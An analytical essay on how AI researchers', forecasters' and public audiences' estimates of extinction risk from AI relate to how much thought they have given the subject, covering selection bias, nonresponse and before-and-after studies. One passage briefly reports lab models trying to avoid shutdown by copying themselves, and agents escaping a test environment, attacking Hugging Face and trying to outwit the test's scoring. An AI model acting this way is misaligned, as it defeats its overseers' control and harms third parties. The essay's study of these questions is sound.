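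| Group | Replies | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 60% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% | 50% |

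Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Those participants differed from the most-cited authors in their interests. They had attended conferences about building general intelligence, or about its risks, when most AI researchers were working on narrower problems. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised those conferences and the philosophy one, so both groups of attendees knew who was running the survey.

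The AGI participants gave higher probabilities than the most-cited authors to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They were also much more confident that machines far beyond human ability would soon follow HLMI. If an extremely bad outcome requires such machines, we can estimate the risk from building them by dividing each group's probability of that outcome by its probability of such machines. This gives about 27% for the AGI participants and 16% for the most-cited authors, a much smaller gap than the one between their original answers of 24% and 8%. The estimate is crude because it divides a mean by a median, but it suggests that much of the disagreement may have been about how powerful AI would become.

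The philosophy audience is harder to describe as AI enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom say its members were often critical of claims about easy progress in AI, yet the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 18%. People can doubt that HLMI is near and still expect it to go badly. The survey also asked respondents to rate their own expertise, but the paper gives only the overall averages, so it doesn't show whether those who rated themselves highly were more worried.

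### What worries researchers most

A much larger survey appears to contradict all this. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

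Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, counted some closely related worries separately. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 8.4% of answers. About the same share of people in industry and academia named existential risk.

These results are compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and be certain that people already use it to spread false information. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry because she sees it every day, and still answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. The open question records only each person's greatest worry, so it misses concerns that many people hold but don't rank first.

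A probability question has the opposite bias, because it asks about extinction when people might never have raised it, and then requires a number. Someone who has barely considered the matter may write 5% because it sounds suitably small. Karanam's results are good evidence that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. They don't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, although the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", implies that they are unconcerned.

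The XPT superforecasters, by contrast, thought extinction from AI very unlikely but still treated the risk as a high priority. When the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

### People who know the arguments and reject them

Some of the best-known sceptics have given the subject at least as much attention as those who are worried. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of extinction from AI below that of extinction from an asteroid. All three have worked on neural networks for decades, so differences in technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

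The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written extensively against the arguments for existential risk from AI, in 2021 put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At least a tenth of the XPT superforecasters gave a lower probability for extinction by 2100, though his figure seems extremely low beside the safety researchers' answers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, calls extinction pretty unlikely but thinks the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of COVID is fairly high, so he would look unconcerned in a survey that asked only about extinction.

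Some sceptics, including the publication *AI as Normal Technology*, have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain, and have too little evidence behind them, to guide action. People who hold this view have a reason not to answer a question that asks for a probability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published a book on the limits of computers in 1972, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. The results therefore leave out the opinion of someone who had thought about AI for four decades.

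Sceptics can also accept the logic of an argument and reject one of its premises. Instrumental convergence, for example, is a claim about systems that pursue goals. One respondent to Field's survey objected that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. If that remains true of more capable systems, the argument doesn't apply to them. People worried about AI reply that developers are building systems to pursue goals with less and less supervision. People who have read the same papers can still disagree about what future AI will be like. Of the 23 or so respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about seven expected future AIs to be tools without goals.

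The table below compares the main results. For probabilities, the last column also gives their difference in log-odds, though some are means and others are medians.

| Measure | Sample | Which group was more worried? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported thought | ESPAI 2023: 1,113 people with more thought, 621 with less | More thought | Median 9% against 5% (0.6 in log-odds) |
| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Field: 111 AI experts | More familiar | Correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated |
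| Working on AI safety | Field: about 7 safety researchers, 55 academics | Safety researchers | Agreement that the risks are overstated: 1.57 against 3.27 out of 5 |
| Leading work on AI safety or existential risk | 59 summit attendees (2026), 1,580 ESPAI respondents (2024) | Summit attendees | Median 25% against 10% (1.1), on different questions |
| AI expertise, against forecasting record | XPT: 29 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | AI experts | Median 3% against 0.38% (2.1) |
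| AI expertise, against other expertise | XPT: 29 AI experts, about 24 nuclear and biological experts | AI experts, but chance could explain it | Median 3% against 2% (0.4) |
| Attending a conference on general AI | Müller and Bostrom: 72 participants, 29 highly cited authors | Conference participants | Mean 24% against 8% (1.3) |
| Greatest worry, in an open question | Karanam: 3,718 answers | No comparison by thought or knowledge | 3.4% named existential risk |

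## Could worry be the reason people think about AI risk?

In most of these comparisons, people who had paid more attention to AI risk were also more worried about it. But respondents had themselves chosen how much attention to pay, often years earlier, and what they already believed may have influenced that choice. A survey that measures both attention and worry on the same day can't show which came first.

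### Three explanations

Thinking about AI risk may make people more worried about it. A researcher who has never considered what very capable AI might do could read the arguments, find them better than she expected and raise her estimate of the risk. If that is typical, respondents who have thought a lot about AI risk have learned something by doing so, and the others would move towards their view if they did the same reading.

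Worry may also lead people to think about AI risk. A researcher who already suspects that AI will lead to disaster has a reason to read about it. If he then says he has thought "a great deal" about the risk, that would be a result of his worry, and the reading might not have changed his views.

Something else may cause both the worry and the thinking. People whose friends talk about AI risk hear the arguments more often, and may also feel some pressure to agree. In the XPT, experts were far more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Temperament could also cause both, since someone who enjoys long chains of speculative reasoning will probably spend more time on the subject and find its conclusions easier to accept. Employers matter too. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to build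 AI without causing a catastrophe, and both companies have attracted many employees who share that aim. Someone who takes a job there for that reason will then hear about the risk at work every week.

Each explanation predicts something beyond the link itself:

| Explanation | What else we should see |
|---|---|
| Thinking raises concern | People's estimates rise after they study the subject |
| Concern prompts thinking | People who go on to study the subject are already more worried than others before they start |
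| Something else causes both | The link weakens among people with similar friends, employers or temperaments |

Worry could lead people to think about AI risk and also grow as they think about it. Someone who is slightly worried might read a book on the subject, become more worried, and read another. ESPAI can't separate these steps because it records each respondent's views only once per round.

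Some sceptics offer a simpler explanation, that safety researchers exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on it. But companies that sell AI also have a financial reason to play the danger down, so the argument applies equally to them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

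### Who becomes curious

The audience at the Harvard event included people near the start of this process. The talk was based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who completed the surveys both before and after it, 16 had previously heard little or nothing about the arguments for existential risk from AI, while 42 had heard a great deal or considered themselves experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between people's prior exposure to the arguments and how high they put the risk before the talk.

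The newcomers hadn't studied the arguments at length, so long study can't have caused their worry. They were worried first and came to learn more afterwards, which fits the idea that concern prompts thinking. But the event's title probably put off people who find AI risk absurd, however much they had read, so the audience may have lacked the unworried people needed for a comparison. And with only 89 people, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.2 to be significant.

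### Who enters the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the most detailed argument about who enters AI research, though it concerns when human-level AI will arrive and not how dangerous it will be. It claims that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated factors, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts will therefore tend to give earlier dates than a random group of people would if they became equally well informed, but no such group exists to survey.

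AI Impacts looked for signs of this bias in a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. The collection is small. Since 2000, it has 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everyone else. AI Impacts treats the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias and concludes that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades".

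AI Impacts also acknowledges that expertise could explain the same gaps. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more about how to build such a system, in which case AI Impacts says it would be worth finding out what they knew. The gaps may also not be an upper limit on the bias. If technical knowledge makes people more cautious, so that they give later dates, it would hide part of the selection effect, and the true bias could be larger than the gaps.

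Later forecasts give some support to the expertise explanation. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, the median AGI conference participant gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, ten years earlier than the median among the most-cited AI authors. According to Portfolio, ESPAI respondents as a group put the 50% date at 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in the 2024 round, although ESPAI's definition of HLMI is more demanding. The wider field now gives almost the same date that AGI enthusiasts gave more than a decade ago. If that date had only reflected their enthusiasm, we would expect the rest of the field to have moved away from it. HLMI hasn't arrived, though, and both groups could still be wrong.

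"Optimism" in AI Impacts' argument covers two different beliefs, either of which is a reason to join the field. Expecting powerful AI soon pushes estimates of extinction risk up, while expecting it to be good for people pushes them down. So it is unclear whether selection into AI research makes the average researcher's estimate too high or too low.

The decision to work on AI safety is easier to interpret. Few people would spend their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe they considered impossible, so safety researchers were probably more worried than other AI researchers from the start. We would therefore expect them to give high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk.

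### How little selection it would take

In ESPAI, the median estimate of extinction risk was 9% in the high-thought group and 5% in the low-thought group, a much smaller gap than the one between safety researchers and other people. A simple model shows how weak a selection effect could produce the whole difference between the two ESPAI groups. The model is only illustrative, and it assumes that thinking about AI risk doesn't change anyone's estimate.

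The two medians differ by 0.63 in log-odds. Suppose that before respondents thought seriously about the subject, their estimates in log-odds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If that curve were centered on 6%, about two-thirds of them would have started between 1% and 32%.

Suppose also that the attention they later gave the subject followed a bell curve. The high-thought group made up about 41% of the sample and the low-thought group about 23%, so in the model they are the top 41% and the bottom 23% in attention. Average attention is 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in the top 41% of a bell curve and 1.32 below it in the bottom 23%, so the groups are about 2.27 standard deviations apart.

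If r is the correlation between people's earlier concern and their later attention, the expected gap between the groups is

gap = r × 2 × 2.27

Setting the gap to 0.63 gives a weak correlation (r ≈ 0.14). Earlier concern would account for only about 2% of the variation in attention. In about 54% of randomly chosen pairs of respondents, the one who had thought more would also have started out more worried, compared with 50% by chance.

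The answer depends on the assumed spread of early opinions, which nobody has measured. The correlation would have to be 0.28 if the standard deviation were 1, but only 0.09 if it were 3. The model also treats the two medians as exact, although they come from round-number answers, and treats attention as a continuous scale, although respondents chose one of five steps. It assumes that neither worry nor attention affected who answered the survey.

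Because the model starts by assuming that thinking has no effect, it can't be evidence that thinking has no effect. Dropping that assumption shows how many explanations fit the same two medians:

| Correlation between earlier concern and attention | Gap from selection (log-odds) | Gap that thinking must supply | What thinking would do to the odds, high-thought group relative to low-thought group |
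|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | −0.63 | +1.26 | Multiply them by about 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.63 | Multiply them by about 1.9 |
| 0.14 | +0.63 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.28 | +1.26 | −0.63 | Roughly halve them |

In the last row, thinking about AI risk makes people less worried, but those who have thought more about it are still more worried because they started out much more worried. In the first row, the people who take up the subject start out unworried, and thinking about it makes them much more worried. ESPAI's medians fit both cases equally well.

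The same weak correlation would produce larger gaps in more selective groups. If attention to AI risk follows a bell curve, the most attentive 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.14 and a median estimate of 10% for the whole field, that group would have a median of about 19% even if they had learned nothing from their reading. A summit for leaders in AI safety is selective in this way, so high estimates there are weak evidence that expertise raises concern.

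### People who drop out

Selection also happens when people stop reading about AI risk. Two researchers might read the same article on the subject. One finds the argument weak, stops there and tells a survey that she has thought about AI risk "a little". The other finds it convincing, reads for another year and answers "a lot". The resulting link between thought and worry comes from how they judged the article, before most of the reading took place. The researcher who stopped was right not to waste a year on the argument if it is bad, but she missed something important if it is good. How long each of them read doesn't tell us which of them judged it correctly.

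Worried people leave too, and some leave AI research altogether. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the companies were racing to build systems they couldn't fully control. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Hubinger was still at Anthropic, where he works on aligning its systems with human values.

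Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. These cases suggest that worried people have more reason to stay if their job is to reduce the danger. Others may move into campaigning or policy, and if they stop publishing research, ESPAI's organisers stop inviting them. The remaining researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk would then look less worried than the whole group of people who have studied it.

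A similar problem affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters in the XPT. A superforecaster who became convinced that AI might end civilisation could have given up general forecasting to work on AI risk, and might then have entered the tournament as an expert. This would have made the superforecasters look less worried, in addition to the more familiar effect of making the experts look more worried. Nobody has published a count of these career changes, so we can't tell whether they had a noticeable effect on the medians.

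### Who speaks in public

Public statements are an even more selective sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that this is mainly because people tend to voice opinions they think others don't hold, and because a danger seems more worth discussing when it is close. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that this makes the median public prediction earlier than the survey median by less than a decade.

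Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people who have worked at these companies are very worried, but can't establish how common that worry is among their colleagues.

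AI Impacts expects surveys to suffer less from this problem. Answering one is quick and usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before seeing the questions. They also don't need to have anything surprising to say.

### Who answers the survey

Most people invited to ESPAI still don't answer it, and some of them object to its approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI would exist, because not every researcher accepts that it will.

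Some people with such objections answer the survey anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did so and regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Other people ignore the survey for reasons unrelated to its subject. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, said she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents would be mostly junior people and people keen to be heard.

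Grace and colleagues tried both to reduce participation bias and to measure it. To see how payment affected the response rate, they offered a reward to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so they offered the reward to everyone. They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded:

| Group | Participation in 2023 |
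|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average |

The citation figure fits Mitchell's suspicion, but senior and junior respondents gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates, so the shortage of researchers from Asia probably slightly lowered the overall estimates.

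These checks can detect bias only if it is correlated with traits that people list on a web page. Two professors of the same age, sex and citation count can hold opposite views about extinction, and if only the worried one replies, comparing the demographics of those who replied and those who didn't will not reveal the bias.

About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if those who left or skipped the extinction question had been the least worried. These figures don't cover the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, or the far larger number who never opened it.

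The response rate was 15%, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size but leaves a lot of room for doubt. Among respondents, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction on the general wording. The share among everyone invited would be about 7% if every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, and about 92% if they would all have answered 10% or more. The true share is surely much closer to 47% than to either extreme, but only because most people ignore surveys for reasons like Mitchell's.

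Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, knows of a few people who refused to take the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of non-responses, which she thinks is too high. Even at 10%, these people would be only 8.5% of everyone invited, so the effect would be small. If they would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other non-respondents resemble respondents, including everyone would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 57.8% to about 53%. The median would stay at 5%.

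Worried researchers may also be more willing to take part in the survey. Grace says that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented, and a few people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only about a tenth of respondents chose the highest level on the scale of how much they had thought about the subject, and the low-thought group's median extinction estimate was also 5%, so the headline figure doesn't depend on the respondents who had thought a lot about it.

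Many researchers in the sample were unimpressed by other people's fears. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

All these checks concern the overall level of worry. The difference between the thought groups is more easily distorted by who replies. Suppose that 40% of all high-thought researchers would give extinction at least a 10% chance, the same share as among everyone else. If the worried ones answered the survey 16% of the time and the unworried ones 13% of the time, 45% of the high-thought *respondents* would give at least 10%. That five-point gap would come entirely from who chose to reply, and it is close to the largest that the published medians allow. The absence of people like Dietterich, who has strong views on the subject and dislikes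 the survey, could cause it. This bias can't be detected from the low-thought group's median of 5%, since people who have barely considered the subject have little reason to refuse the survey over it.

A 2019 survey by another team gives another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML a similar five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of 2,652 people took part, about 20%, and that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The gap could be due to different respondents, the year or details of the questionnaire. Portfolio reports that ESPAI's response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 round, when the general extinction median doubled. Researchers may have become more worried as AI advanced, or fewer unworried ones may have replied.

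Müller and Bostrom feared that people who thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore their survey, so their invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was misguided. They then chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did.

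The two highly cited authors among them gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI that were about 25 years earlier than their group's median, while the philosophy participant gave a date decades later than the median for that conference. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they acknowledge that three people are too few for a confident judgement. They compared only the dates, not the probabilities of a bad outcome, so this couldn't have detected a difference in worry. They also left out the AGI conference, where the response rate was 65% and where they thought any bias would be towards enthusiasm.

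### Philosophy of religion and climate science

Specialists in other fields also differ from their colleagues. Philosophers of religion are far more often theists than other philosophers are, and climate specialists agree more widely than other scientists that human activity is warming the planet. Yet many people who treat the agreement of climate specialists as good evidence would not treat the theism of philosophers of religion the same way.

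One reason is that many religious people grow up with their faith, long before they could study a formal argument for God's existence. A philosopher who believes in God has an obvious reason to specialise in philosophy of religion, while one who is sure there is no God may prefer to work on something else. We would therefore expect most of the specialists to be theists even if the arguments persuaded nobody. They could still be right, and they probably do know the arguments better than their colleagues.

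Selection exists in climate science too, since people who care about the environment may be more likely to study it. The difference is that others can test the specialists' claim with measurements. If greenhouse gases are causing the warming, the lower atmosphere should warm while the stratosphere above it cools, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Weather balloons and satellites have recorded warming below and cooling above, and their readings don't depend on what climate scientists believe.

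AI risk falls between these cases. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against a measurement, but researchers can test some of the claims behind it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The only trait with a median answer below "even chance" was taking actions to attain power. Hindustan Times reports that researchers have since shown that AI models in the lab can learn to seek power and try to avoid shutdown, for instance by trying to copy themselves to another server. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored and outwit it.

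This evidence supports people who predicted that AI systems would gain unauthorised access in pursuit of other goals, regardless of why those people became worried. It is much less useful for judging whether the chance of extinction is nearer 5% or 9%, because a researcher could expect such incidents and still think that people will learn to prevent them. Unlike a philosopher's religious upbringing, the beliefs ESPAI's respondents held before they began to think about AI risk are not on record.

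## Does more thought or discussion change people's estimates?

Researchers can account for people's existing concern about AI risk by recording their estimates, having them study or discuss the subject, and then asking them again. Someone who was worried from the start is worried in both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes her earlier concern and leaves the change that took place during the study. A survey that compares different people can't separate such a change from the concern they already had.

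Asking the same people for estimates before and after a discussion also has problems. If a powerful new AI system comes out in between, it may change their estimates more than the discussion does. To separate these effects, researchers need a control group of similar people who answer the same questions twice but don't take part in the discussion. Participants also drop out, which can shift the median even if nobody has changed their mind. The reading may argue mostly for one side, in which case the study measures how persuasive that side is. Participants may also give the answer they think the organisers hope for.

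### Four months of paid debate

The organisers of the XPT wanted superforecasters and experts to try to persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

Their forecasts hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed. Nobody can check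 a forecast about 2100 for decades, so participants risked little embarrassment if they were wrong.

As evidence, Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than today's would make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

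Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one recalled often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback and having forgotten most of the question by then. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so about half of the experts had left before the end and could no longer persuade anyone. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that the arguments about AI extinction were new to many participants, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

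### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute had by then run a smaller project that answers part of Alexander's objection. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

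The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and other material on AI risk. Most also attended question sessions with outside experts on the subject. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

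Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typo | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |

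The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In log-odds, the gap shrank by only 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3.

Even this small convergence wasn't all due to the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the policy response. One of those three said thinking harder about regulation, which they had left out of their original model, had lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it likelier that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason.

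After 80 hours of studying the arguments, the sceptics' median had risen by 0.02 percentage points and their mean had fallen. If studying the arguments usually made people much more worried, that should have been enough time to move them noticeably. But these sceptics had already spent months in the XPT without being persuaded, and anyone whose estimate the debate had raised above 1% would not have qualified for the group. The results therefore don't show how someone hearing the arguments for the first time would react.

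Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer. They trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

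The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. One of the best indicators the participants found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. According to the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 points. The participants expected to keep disagreeing even with much better evidence.

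### An hour at Harvard

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 included people much newer to the subject. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't move. The median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Taking the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The less people had known beforehand, the more they moved:

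| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if people learn from arguments, since hearing the same argument again teaches little. It also produced the opposite of ESPAI's pattern. Familiarity had no significant link to estimated risk before the event, but afterwards the people who had known more beforehand gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). A survey taken only as the audience left would have made it look as if knowing the arguments makes people less worried, when in fact the newcomers had just become more worried.

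However, the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest. The row for experts is based on two people.

The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also co-wrote the paper. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and 24 answered only the second. Both surveys took place on the day of the event, so the paper can't show whether the change lasted beyond that day.

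### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates looked for longer-lasting effects. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen because they had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented them with arguments about advanced AI, including one about the alignment problem, and asked for their opinions.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask about lasting effects. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Researchers new to AI safety may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, but the evidence for this was weak.

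The question in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* allowed only yes or no, so we can't tell which way researchers' beliefs moved. A researcher who decided the arguments were weaker than she had feared would also have answered yes. During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. The interviews are decent evidence that a single conversation can affect a researcher's beliefs for months, but they don't show whether it raised anyone's probability of catastrophe.

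### Experiments with headlines and arguments

Random assignment solves the control-group problem. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result as evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out another.

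Participants were randomly assigned to headlines, so earlier worry can't explain the difference. Exposure to talk of catastrophe does raise concern, at least briefly. But reading a headline takes seconds, so this effect comes from exposure and involves very little thinking. The shift after Field's short readings for AI experts was too small to rule out chance.

People can also be concerned about a risk without being willing to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. These results are only weak evidence of what probability people would give to extinction.

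A test described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closer to answering this question, because it measured changes in probability. The organisers, who called it a casual survey, showed members of the American public arguments that AI is dangerous, and a control argument. People gave every argument, including the control, an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because change comes too fast. Arguments about new artificial agents with bad aims were less effective, and the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. One reader of the post remarked that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the direction of the effect.

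### How far people move

The table below compares these changes in log-odds. For the Harvard groups, it adds each group's average change to the audience's starting mean of 50.5%, because the groups began with similar estimates.

| People | Activity | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, a little familiarity | An hour's talk and discussion | about +0.5 |
| Harvard, a great deal of familiarity | The same | about +0.1 |
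| Harvard, self-described experts | The same | about −0.2 |
| Sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* | A median of 80 hours of reading and debate | +0.2 |
| Concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement* | A median of 31 hours of debate | −0.3 |

The studies suggest that people become modestly more concerned when they are new to the arguments and hear mostly the case for worry. Among people who already know the debate, changes are small and go in both directions. None of the studies found a change large enough to move a typical sceptic's estimate to that of a typical safety researcher.

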